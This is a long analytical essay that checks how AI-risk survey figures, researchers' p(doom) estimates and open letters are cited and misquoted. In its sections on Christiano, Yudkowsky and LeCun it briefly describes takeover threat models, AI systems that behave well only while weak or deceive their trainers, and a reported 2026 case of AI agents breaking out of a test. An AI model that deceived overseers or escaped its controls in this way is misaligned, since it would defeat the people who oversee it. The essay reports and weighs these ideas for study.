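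Some of the other objections are fair. Techdirt points out that the control question has no deadline and that "disempowerment of the human species" is vague. It also notes that Katja Grace, who led the survey, has written that AI "seems decently likely to literally destroy humanity". Her view is a good reason to check her methods and data closely, but it doesn't show that either is wrong.

In October 2025, the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper that covers the 2022 and 2023 results, so Techdirt's 2023 objection that no peer-reviewed journal had published the survey no longer holds. Techdirt had argued that this was "not a coincidence", but as AI Impacts points out, the same journal had already published the nearly identical 2016 survey.

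### The same question a year later

AI Impacts asked the control question again in October 2023, which provides a check on whether the earlier result, based on 162 answers, was a fluke. This time 661 people answered. The median was again 10%, and 51% answered 10% or more, with a margin of error of just under 4 points. Almost everyone who started the survey finished it, so dropout could not have changed the result much. But 85% of the people contacted still didn't take part, so non-response could have changed it a lot.

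The repeat makes Harris's number look more reliable, but it also shows that he picked the question with the most alarming answers. On the other three questions about the worst outcomes, 38% to 47% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%. Sundin makes a similar complaint about the 2022 results, where the median answer to the question about control was twice that for the general question.

Baobao Zhang and colleagues got a still lower result in 2019, when they surveyed 524 researchers who had published at the same two conferences. The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%, which means that fewer than half gave 10% or more. AI Impacts describes Zhang's question as similar but not identical to its own, so the difference may come from the wording as much as from a change in opinion.

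### The airplane

When Holt asked Raskin on NBC what he himself thought of the risk, Raskin answered "I don't know!" and turned to the airplane comparison. People probably remember the claim more for that comparison than for the percentage.

Sundin objected in May 2023 that the airplane didn't exist yet. Nobody knew how to build artificial general intelligence, he argued, let alone superintelligence, so asking AI researchers about the danger was like asking the Wright brothers about the risks of flying in a jumbo jet. The argument is weaker now, after more than three years of rapid progress. It also works better as a criticism of the number than as reassurance, because if the Wright brothers couldn't have judged the safety of a jumbo jet, they couldn't have promised that it was safe either.

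The comparison is also weak because the survey respondents lacked the kind of evidence engineers use. An engineer who gives a particular plane a 10% chance of crashing has presumably seen test results for that plane or knows how often similar ones have failed. Harris's audience could easily have mistaken the respondents' guesses for professional findings.

"Believe" in the talk may also be too strong a word for what respondents did. In a discussion of the forum post *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, participants tried to explain why machine-learning researchers seem so relaxed if half of them see a 10% chance that their work will end in an existential catastrophe. One suggestion was that most of them have no settled probability, and that the number they write down in a survey doesn't guide what they think or do. This fits the evidence that rewording a question can change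 the answers a lot. But it doesn't show that the researchers were secretly confident of safety, because someone without a settled opinion could as easily have written 0%, and a quarter of those who answered the 2022 question about "extremely bad" outcomes did.

The airplane argument hardly depends on whether the share is exactly half. If half the engineers put the risk at 10% and the rest put it at zero, the average is 5%. If only 38% of them say 10%, the average is 3.8%. Nobody would board in either case. Critics focused much of their effort on the share, but the argument depends far more on whether the people giving the numbers are in a position to know the risk.

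### A procedure, applied to another headline

Some reports also garbled the 2023 survey. Semafor's *Researchers think there’s a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* reported that "a majority thought there was a 5% chance" that AI could pose an existential threat, and that nearly 58% of more than 2,700 researchers agreed that AI could have catastrophic consequences. The following steps would catch these problems, and they work for most secondhand survey claims.

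1. **Find the first source.** The number of respondents identifies it as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Other news articles are no substitute, because they may have copied the same mistake.
2. **Read the exact question.** Nobody asked these researchers whether they agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe. They divided 100% among five outcomes, and 58% of them gave *at least* 5% to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Semafor dropped "at least" and turned a probability into agreement with a statement.
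3. **Count who answered, and find out why the others didn't.** The question went to everyone who took the survey, and 2,704 of 2,778 answered. Here the gap that matters is again the 85% of people contacted who never took the survey. For a question that went to a random quarter of respondents, a small count would be no cause for suspicion.
4. **Check the condition and the dates.** Respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, and the question covered the long run. They answered in October 2023, so a writer who cites the result in 2026 should give the year.
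5. **Look for corrections and later versions.** AI Impacts' first report on the 2022 survey gave 2059 as the year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, while the journal article gives 2060. A demand for a correction is not a correction, though. Techdirt called on *The New York Times* and *Time* to correct their op-eds, which tells a reader that someone disputed the claim but not that either publication accepted the criticism.
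6. **Restate the claim at its true strength.** In an October 2023 survey with a 15% response rate, 58% of AI researchers who answered gave at least a 5% chance that machines able to outperform people at every task would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction.

The last step usually makes the sentence longer and duller. Harris's claim would become: "In a 2022 survey of authors at two AI conferences, about half of the 162 who were asked gave at least a 10% chance that humans' inability to control AI would lead to extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment." A speaker with less time could correct the worst inaccuracies by saying "about half of the AI researchers who answered one survey question" and "extinction or something comparably bad".

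Deadlines deserve particular attention because forecasts with similar percentages can be very different predictions. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. The percentage resembles the survey result, but it is one person's estimate, covers only extinction, and has a ten-year limit, while the control question had no time limit.

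### The opposite mistake

The 5% median is the probability that the middle respondent gave, not the share of respondents who were worried. A writer who confuses the two might err in the other direction and reassure people that only 5% of AI researchers think AI could wipe out humanity. In 2022, about 75% of those who answered gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability above 0%.

Sundin makes a milder error of this kind while correcting Harris. He writes in his summary that twice as many respondents "believed in a good outcome than a bad one". Of 559 people, 110 gave at least a 50% chance to an extremely good outcome, and 50 gave at least that to an extremely bad one. Those two groups make up less than 30% of the sample, so he describes the beliefs of a minority as if everyone had taken a side.

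### How common misquotation is

Such mistakes are common even in journals that expect careful citation. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) pooled 28 studies that compared articles' statements with their cited sources. It estimated that about 25% of the citations misrepresented the source, and that about 12% contained a major error, such as citing a source that doesn't support the statement. A 2025 update by the same authors, which drew on more studies, put the total at about 17%, with roughly half of the errors serious. These rates may not apply to journalism or talks, where fewer people check the references, but they suggest that a citation alone is not strong evidence that a claim is right.

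Chatbots can also invent plausible quotations. In a test published in February 2025, the BBC asked four chatbots 100 questions about the news and had its journalists review the answers. The chatbots had altered or made up 13% of the quotations they attributed to BBC articles. A larger test by the European Broadcasting Union, published that October, found serious sourcing problems in 31% of about 3,000 answers. Newer models have replaced those tested, so today's rates may well be lower, but readers still need to open the source to check a chatbot's quotation.

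Sundin was more hopeful in 2023, when he suggested that Harris, Tegmark and Harari could have avoided their mistake by letting an AI check their writing. He described how a chatbot had once warned him that it couldn't find a report he had cited. The report did exist, but his footnote explains that it came out in 2022 and the chatbot's training data stopped in 2021. The AI Impacts survey also came out in 2022, so it could not have been in that training data either.

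## Lists of named researchers' probabilities of catastrophe

Wikipedia's article on p(doom) has a table of 39 people's probabilities that AI leads to catastrophe. They range from 0% for the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen to as much as 99.999999% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Because the table gives names, anyone can compare a figure with what the person said. Most of the entries examined below have some basis in the person's words, but many omit what the figure was about.

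The people in the table include a live streamer, two technology journalists and a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. Nine of the 39 entries have no date. Two entries, for Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, give only ">0%", which rules out only a probability of zero.

### Hinton's two numbers

One of the better entries is for Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in physics for work on neural networks. It gives "10–20%" as his all-things-considered view and ">50%" as his independent impression, based on his own reasoning alone. Both figures come from a June 2024 question session with METR, an organization that tests AI models. Hinton said he actually thought the risk was more than 50%, but "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". He put it at "sort of 10 to 20%" after taking into account the opinions of everybody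 he knew.

A list can make experts seem to agree more than they do if they have adjusted their probabilities to account for each other's views. Suppose one researcher's own reasoning leads to 60%, another's leads to zero, and each gives the other's judgment the same weight as their own. Both would report 30%, and the list would not show that they disagree about the arguments.

News reports usually give only Hinton's lower number, and they attach different outcomes and deadlines to it. In 2024 he applied it to "the existential threat" and gave no date. Axios reports a 10–20% chance of human extinction, and The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* adds "within the next three decades". Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years. Hinton has spoken about this many times, so the reports may all be accurate, but they describe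 different forecasts, and a reader can't tell from "10–20%" alone which one he meant.

Geoffrey Hinton doesn't claim that his estimates are precise. When a CBS interviewer asked him in March 2023 for the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he answered "somewhere between, um, naught percent and 100 percent" (*Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*). In a later interview quoted by Fortune, he said the chance of AI becoming much smarter than people and taking over was very likely more than 1% and less than 99%. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

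### Four numbers for Christiano

Paul Christiano used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning language models and joined its board in September 2026. Wikipedia lists his probability of catastrophe as 50%, citing an article in *The Independent* from May 3, 2023. Fortune's *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (2023), published the same day, reported his estimate as 10 to 20% for an AI takeover with many or most humans dead.

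Both reports have a basis in what Christiano believed. Six days earlier he had published a breakdown of his views, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* turns into diagrams. It has three parts:

- a 22% chance of an AI takeover, made up of 15% for systems that people build and 7% for smarter systems that those systems build
- a further 9% chance that most humans die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war
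- a further 15% chance that people ruin their future in some other way during a period of rapid change, for example by creating a permanent dystopia

These add up to 46%, Christiano's probability that humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete. He also gave an 11% chance that most humans die because of a takeover. Adding the 9% for other causes gives 20% for most humans dying.

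Rounding Christiano's 46% to 50% does no harm, because he asked readers to treat the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures" and said he might answer 33% one day and 66% another. The word "doom" is a bigger problem, because a third of the 46% involves neither a takeover nor mass death. A footnote to Wikipedia's table now gives the smaller figures too, but it describes the 20% as the chance of human extinction. Christiano wrote "most humans die", and explained in a reply to a reader that he meant more than half, which could leave billions of people alive.

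His latest statement sounds much gloomier, but it is a conditional forecast. Axios quotes him as writing in September 2026 that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects that "we will permanently lose control of it". The 22% was not conditional, since it allowed for everything people would do to prevent a takeover. In 2023 he had already put the chance of takeover by systems that people build at about 50% if nobody tried to avoid it. He may have become more worried since then, but the two statements don't prove it.

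### A 2011 answer with a 2025 date

The table lists Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, at "c. 5–50%" and dates the estimate May 23, 2025. According to the reference in *P(doom)*, a copy of the Wikipedia article from August 2025, that is the date a Wikipedia editor retrieved the interview in which Legg gave the answer. The interview was posted on LessWrong in 2011. Someone seems to have put the retrieval date in the date column, and a reader would naturally assume that Legg formed this opinion after seeing modern chatbots.

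The interviewer asked for the probability of human extinction as a result of "badly done AI". Legg replied that extinction would probably happen eventually, but that it mattered a lot whether it happened within a year of something like human-level AI or within a million years. For extinction within a year, he said "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. The table leaves out the one-year limit, the condition that the AI is badly done, and the disclaimer. The dash between the two numbers is also doubtful, because Legg seems to have been showing how little he knew rather than giving a range.

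Two other entries have milder problems with dates. The table dates the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% to October 2023, when a news article mentioned it. AI Impacts, whose own list gives an outcome and a year for each estimate, traces the figure to Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, where it is his probability of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is listed at "10–25%", dated September 17, 2025, when Axios reported his remark that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". But the August 2025 copy of the list already had that range, with two sources from 2023, so the date is newer than the range. The remark is also a poor basis for comparing Amodei with people who gave odds of extinction, because things could go really badly without people losing control of AI, let alone dying out.

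### An asteroid, a range of opinions and a misread article

Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs after leaving Meta, is listed at "<0.01%". A note explains the figure as "less likely than an asteroid wiping us out", and the citation is to TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, which calls LeCun one of the "three godfathers of AI" and says he "currently works at Meta". PauseAI, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI, describes him in almost the same words in its *List of p(doom) values* and also mentions the asteroid. Both pages give a biological weapon and a nuclear war as examples of doom.

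TechRadar probably took its material from PauseAI. If so, Wikipedia's citation leads back to another list rather than to LeCun, and someone else may have turned his comparison with an asteroid into a percentage.

"Less than 0.01%" is also a poor conversion of LeCun's asteroid comparison. Impacts like the one that killed the dinosaurs happen about once in 100 million years, or one chance in a million per century. "Less than 0.01%" allows anything up to one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. LeCun was presumably making a point rather than calculating a probability. In 2026 he told Axios that any guess is a wild one and that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Most people think a nuclear holocaust is far more likely than a giant asteroid impact, so this comparison is compatible with a much higher probability. An accurate entry would say that LeCun considers the risk very low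 and has offered comparisons instead of a number.

The entry for Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is "10–90%". It comes from a 2022 post about what might happen if transformative AI arrived very soon. Karnofsky wrote that he didn't have much sympathy for anyone who put the odds of AI takeover in that situation under 10% or over 90%. The table makes this range of opinions he found reasonable look like his own estimate, which could have been anywhere within it. The August 2025 copy had him at 50% and cited a magazine article, so using his own words is still an improvement.

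The figure listed for Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, changed from 50% in the August 2025 copy to 20% in the current table. Both versions cite the same July 2023 article from Australia's ABC News, in which Bengio says he "got around, like, 20 per cent". His inputs included a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a greater than 50% chance that AI or people would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. Whoever wrote 50% probably mistook an input for the result. The two inputs multiply to more than 25%, so Bengio must have lowered the figure for another reason, perhaps because an attack on humanity might fail.

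### Irving, Hubinger and the missing deadline

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Safety Institute, was added to the table in October 2026 at 50%. According to a footnote, this applies only if someone creates artificial superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, is listed at ">10%", which according to his footnote is for human extinction within a decade.

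One person could hold both views, even though Irving's probability is five times as high. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance of superintelligence within ten years, and a 50% chance that it quickly kills everyone if it arrives. Their probability of extinction within ten years is then 0.20 × 0.50 = 10%.

Ord's 10% looks almost identical to Hubinger's figure, but it covers a century instead of a decade. If the risk is the same every year, 10% over ten years means 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05% a year. Spread over a hundred years, it means about 0.105% a year. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* converts forecasts into yearly risks like this, but it leaves out one figure from AI Impacts because "their survey sets no date". (The page also cites a 2026 AI Impacts paper on the December 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, so those results now appear to be out.)

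Hubinger's figure is recent enough that anyone can compare the news reports with his post. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, writing that people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Hubinger, who stayed at the company, replied that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of more than 10%. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduces the reply, but the headline drops "more than" and the opening sentence adds the condition "without proper safeguards", which Hubinger didn't state.

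Other outlets mixed up the two men. Briefly News' *Shut It Down* calls Hubinger a former Anthropic employee. Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* puts quotation marks around a claim that blends Coxon's deadline of around 2030 with Hubinger's of 2036. Fortune (2026) quotes Hubinger accurately. It also reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another team at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Marks's statement supports Hubinger's claim that colleagues share his worry, but the 10% estimate is Hubinger's alone.

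### How errors spread between lists

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, list twelve people's probabilities and cite Wikipedia, PauseAI and Field's survey paper. Nine of the twelve match the August 2025 copy of Wikipedia. The other three are the first, third and fourth in this table:

| Person | Wikipedia, August 2025 | Grey and Segerie, September 2025 | Wikipedia, late 2026 |
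|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 50% | 46% | 50%, with a note giving other figures |
| Karnofsky | 50% | 50% | 10–90% |
| Bengio | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Hinton | 10–20%, own impression above 50% | 10–20% | 10–20%, own impression above 50% |
| Musk | 10–30% | 10–30% | 10–20% |

The chapter was more accurate than Wikipedia about Bengio, and it gives Christiano's exact figure, 46%. Grey and Segerie had evidently seen Christiano's breakdown, since they include a diagram of it. They left out the more alarming of Hinton's two numbers.

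Karnofsky's 50% shows the danger of copying. Someone who found it in both Wikipedia and the chapter in 2025 might have taken them for independent sources, but one had probably copied it from the other or from PauseAI. Wikipedia's editors have since replaced the number, but it is still in the chapter, which a future editor could cite to restore it.

Grey and Segerie warn that many of these estimates have no time frame and that people define doom differently, and PauseAI gives similar warnings. But readers can't tell from a general warning which estimates it affects, and they can more easily copy the percentages than the warning.

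### Why the estimates differ

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is listed at ">95%". AI Impacts lists his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* as putting the chance of AI "killing literally everyone" close to 1. Yudkowsky argues there that engineers usually solve hard problems by failing and trying again, but that a failure with an AI much smarter than people would leave nobody to try again. He thinks success with weaker systems is poor evidence of safety, because a system may behave well only while it is too weak to overpower people. He also doubts that training gives AI the goals its trainers want, since evolution selected people for spreading their genes without making that most people's main goal. He thinks it wouldn't help much if one careful company stopped, because others would carry on.

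Christiano's 22% for a takeover comes from uncertainty about the same problem. He wrote in 2023 that he had "very little idea about how real a problem takeover will be", and that nobody had persuaded him it was the default outcome. He didn't know whether AI systems would learn to deceive their trainers, whether models trained to answer easy questions honestly would stay honest on hard ones, or how much useful work AI would do before it could take over. He thought companies might solve enough of the problem because they wanted to sell a good product.

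Bengio also emphasizes uncertainty in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, writing that superhuman abilities could arrive in a few years or take decades. He argues that an AI could be dangerous before it surpassed people at everything, because it could manipulate people or pay them to act for it. He adds that even a small probability of catastrophe deserves attention because so much is at stake. This supports taking precautions but gives no reason to change the 20% estimate.

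LeCun thinks people who fear an AI catastrophe misunderstand intelligence. Asked in 2023 whether AI would take over the world, he told the BBC that this was "a projection of human nature on machines", as Digital Trends reports. On this view, the urge to dominate is a human trait that a very intelligent machine could lack. LeCun has also called a "hard takeoff", in which AI suddenly becomes far more capable, "utterly impossible". In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he calls fears of extinction "extremely destructive" and says they are making some high school students depressed. The fears may well have that effect, but this doesn't bear on whether they are correct.

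LeCun's point about human nature is a weak reply to Yudkowsky's argument, because if instrumental convergence holds, a machine with no urge to dominate would still try to protect itself. LeCun's point about hard takeoff is more relevant. If AI improves gradually, people will probably see serious failures while they can still fix them, which makes Yudkowsky's claim that there is only one try much weaker. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face partly supports both sides. The AI agents broke out of a test presumably without any humanlike wish to rule, which fits Yudkowsky's argument, but people discovered it and could respond, which fits LeCun's.

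A very low number doesn't necessarily mean that someone expects humans to survive. The August 2025 copy listed Richard Sutton, another Turing Award winner, at 0%, with a note that he doesn't consider human extinction necessarily bad. His 0% therefore reflected his view of what counts as a catastrophe, and he could still have thought extinction likely. He is no longer in the table.

### Whether the numbers mean anything

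Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. A trustworthy probability usually comes either from a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or from a theory of how something works. Russian roulette, which PauseAI includes in its ranked list of people's estimates, is an example of the second kind. One pull of the trigger has a one-in-six chance of killing the player because the gun has six chambers and one bullet. Nobody has a comparable record or theory for extinction from AI, so the estimates rest on personal judgment, and nobody can show a record of good judgment about extinctions.

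Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good record on other questions would help, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes exaggerating rare risks. A forecaster who says 1% every time the true chance is 1 in 10,000 exaggerates the risk a hundredfold, but her expected Brier score is worse than a perfect forecaster's by only (0.01 − 0.0001)², or about 0.0001.

Several people in the table accept much of this. Hinton, Legg and LeCun have said that nobody has a good estimate. Christiano wrote that he used numbers to communicate what he believed, not because he had a calibrated model. That is a fair defense of stating a number in conversation, but it gives a government little reason to rely on the number. Only one of his guesses was related to his job, the 15% for takeover by systems that people build, and he advised readers not to defer even to that one.

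Isaac King's objection, that p(doom) is ambiguous, is separate, and it would hold even if everyone had excellent grounds for their numbers. Legg's and Irving's entries bear it out. *We made a map of the doom debate* proposes a remedy in which people name an event *E* and a time frame, then estimate three things: the chance *P(A)* that AI is making *E* more likely, and the chance of *E* if it is and if it isn't. The overall probability is

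*P(E)* = *P(E|A)* × *P(A)* + *P(E|¬A)* × *P(¬A)*

For example, someone might give a 60% chance that AI is raising the risk of nuclear war within 30 years, a 10% chance of war if it is, and a 1% chance if it isn't. The overall probability of war is then 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 6.4%. This format shows where two people disagree, but it doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because each of the three numbers is still a guess.

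Clearer wording wouldn't remove the disagreement either. Carlsmith puts the probability of a catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10%, while AI Impacts lists Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, at 77% for the same catastrophe.

Another reply is that people can't avoid making some estimate. *Munk AI debate*, a response to a 2023 public debate in which LeCun took part, argues that the key question is whether the chance of extinction within 50 years is more like ">10%" or more like "1-in-a-gazillion". In the first case, which the essay considers correct, the risk deserves attention even at the expense of other serious problems. In the second, people can forget about it. The essay is right about the stakes, and anyone who ignores the risk is implicitly treating it as small, but the importance of the question doesn't show that anyone can answer it.

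Karnofsky and Christiano instead conclude from the lack of evidence that nobody should be confident either way. That seems sensible, and it counts against LeCun's near-zero as much as against Yudkowsky's near-certainty. But being unsure about each step can still lead to an overall probability near 0 or 1. Suppose a catastrophe requires six independent things to go wrong, and we know so little that we give each a 50% chance. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. If survival instead requires six independent things to go right, and we give each a 50% chance, the probability of catastrophe is about 98.4%. Carlsmith's argument has the first structure and Yudkowsky's is closer to the second, so part of their disagreement is about how to divide up the question.

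Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these numbers can't support fine calculations, such as whether a policy is worthwhile at 5% but not at 3%. They can still separate people who are very worried from people who aren't, which may be enough for some decisions. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, criticizes people in Silicon Valley for trading p(doom) numbers "a bit like baseball cards", and argues that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would justify shutting down the whole field. For someone who agrees, it doesn't matter whether Christiano's number is 20% or 50%, but she still needs some reason to think that LeCun is wrong, which a list of other people's percentages doesn't provide.

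### Hubinger's entry as a full record

Hubinger's post suits a fuller entry because it is short, public and unusually specific. The entry below keeps the details that news reports changed or left out.

| Detail | Record |
|---|---|
| Person | Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic, where he still worked when he wrote the post |
| Wording | "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." The sentence before it says that AI "could kill all humans" |
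| Outcome | Human extinction caused by AI. Disempowerment that people survive doesn't count |
| Probability | More than 10%, with no upper limit given |
| Condition | None stated, so the figure already allows for whatever safeguards he expects |
| Time limit | September 2036, if "the next decade" means ten years from the post |
| Date | September 8, 2026, in California; September 9 in some other time zones |
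| Source | His own post on X, replying to Jacob Coxon; Maxwell reproduces the text |
| Whose view | His own. He wrote "we" about the belief that AI could kill everyone, but "I personally" about the number |

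## Open letters and jointly signed statements

Evan Hubinger signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter from employees of AI companies, about six weeks before he put the risk of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The letter contains no probabilities, so nobody could have learned his estimate from it. akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) copied the list of signatories and their 70 public comments on July 28, 2026, the day the letter came out. One signatory at Anthropic called it "insane and suicidal" to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them, while another, at Meta, thought the most likely outcomes were good.

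A signature is better evidence of the signer's forecast when the statement makes a claim about probability ("AI will probably escape human control") than when it makes a claim about priority ("the danger deserves more attention") or policy ("governments should ban this"). People who disagree enormously about the probability can still agree on a priority or a policy. For example, James Koppel, who signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause, argued that people shouldn't develop powerful AI if it has even a 1% chance of wiping out humankind.

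### What the four texts claim

The best-known letters are the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) and *Pacing the Frontier*.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the pause letter on March 22, 2023, asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The word "extinction" doesn't appear in the letter, and its gravest concerns are phrased as questions, such as "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" Someone can agree that this is a good question without predicting that loss of control will happen.

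The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement on May 30, 2023, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It is the only one of the four texts that mentions extinction in the words people signed, but its claim is about priority, so a signatory only has to believe that the risk is above zero and worth reducing. The comparison with nuclear war doesn't mean that the two are equally likely.

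The 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely. A separate paragraph of context lists concerns that others have raised, from economic obsolescence to "potential human extinction". People signed only the call for a prohibition, which someone could support purely out of concern for jobs or civil liberties. Some signatories do expect extinction, including one who writes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025) that if anyone builds superintelligence, probably everyone on the planet dies.

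"Pacing the Frontier" makes the most direct claim about the future. Its signatories see "a real risk" that AI progress accelerates "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The phrase "a real risk" rules out a negligible probability, but it could mean 3% or 60%. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They want to be able to slow development if necessary and aren't calling for a stop, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

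| Text | Claim about the future | Request | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Advanced AI can pose "profound risks"; loss of control appears as a question | Pause the largest training runs for at least six months | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and thousands of others |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | A risk of extinction exists (implied) | Make reducing it a global priority | Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among others |
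| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | None in the signed sentence | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold | Bengio, Hinton, Prince Harry, Steve Bannon; later more than 134,000 people |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | A "real risk" that progress outruns control | Develop the tools to pace AI development | More than 1,200 employees of AI companies |

Launch dates also need checking, because sources can differ. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported that the superintelligence statement was launched on October 22, 2025. The Future of Life Institute's list of open letters dates it to September 2025. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), is dated March 2026 but describes the launch as happening "today".

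A long list of names is also weak evidence of how common a view is. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints Andrew Trask's estimate that the 2026 signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The last figure is probably too high, because Trask seems to have counted signatories from all of Google but divided by the staff of DeepMind alone. The list doesn't show what the other 96% or so of employees think. The signatories also include a recruiter and an account executive, so it would be wrong to describe them as "1,200 AI researchers".

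### False names on the pause letter

Some of the names on the 2023 pause letter were fake. The Future of Life Institute had planned to keep the letter private until its launch, but someone shared it early on social media, and pranksters added other people's names. Commenters on *FLI open letter*, a LessWrong post, noticed that the list included Xi Jinping. It also briefly included Yann LeCun, who hadn't signed.

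Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reports that Anthony Aguirre, the institute's vice president, said the signatures of Sam Altman and Bill Gates were fake. He said the institute had removed them and tightened its vetting. Altman's name then reappeared, along with the rapper Ja Rule's, at the top of the list. Anyone who copied Altman's name from the list would have credited him with a position he publicly criticized.

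The Future of Life Institute said in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (March 31, 2023) that it had improved the process and that the names at the top of the list were genuine. It gave no such assurance about the thousands of names below. On a later signature page, the institute describes two levels of checking. Every published name goes through email confirmation, spam and duplicate filters, and staff review. The institute labels signatories "verified" if it contacted them directly or they publicly declared that they had signed.

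Checking a signatory's identity, and not just their email address, matters most for famous names, because a prankster can open an account in a celebrity's name. The Center for AI Safety says in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that it verified signatories by email or personal contact, but it does not specify which method it used for whom.

Vetting may also explain why signature counts differ. Two MIT students who studied the pause letter in the spring of 2023 put the total at over 50,000, while the institute's page shows 31,810. The larger number may include submissions that the institute hadn't yet checked or that it later rejected.

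Of the 1,134 people on the 2026 letter's first-day list, 267 signed anonymously. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) describes the signatories as verified, but outsiders have to trust the organizers about the anonymous ones. The safest way to check that a named person signed is to find a statement in which they confirm it.

### Why people signed the pause letter

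In *Why They're Worried*, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories who had public email addresses and nearly every early signatory associated with MIT. Of the 143 people they contacted, 37 contributed, and 21 of those gave interviews.

Almost none of them had signed in the hope of getting a six-month pause, and several thought it was the wrong request. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, who works on robotics and AI in South Africa, said that "obviously you don't agree with everything when you sign a document like this". He had judged that the letter matched his beliefs on average.

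The signatories signed to get attention. Some hoped to prompt regulators to act, and others wanted to warn the public. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter might help companies justify being cautious when their competitors were rushing. None of these reasons depends on a particular forecast.

Their worries about AI varied just as much and included misinformation, fraud, emotional attachment to chatbots, job losses and autonomous weapons. Koppel was worried mainly about extinction. Vardi said that "doomsday is not upon us" and that people had to deal with the "clear and present danger". Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), worried about propaganda and about systems that pursue exactly what people ask for instead of what they want, a concern Norbert Wiener raised in 1960. Barto signed the extinction statement two months later.

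Struckman and Kupiec report that most of the people they heard from did not envision an apocalypse. This is probably right as a description of the interviews, but it isn't a survey result, because neither of the questionnaires they sent to people without time for an interview included a question about extinction. The closest questions were whether AI would do more good than harm, and whether accidental misalignment was a greater concern than malicious use. They wrote the paper for a university course and acknowledge that their sample was very small and that they chose it in a biased way. They approached only early signatories, many of whom the institute had personally invited, so the thousands who signed later may have had other motives.

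Still, the study shows that not everyone who signed the letter expected AI to end humanity. Most of the signatories worried more about something else, but they may also have thought extinction was possible.

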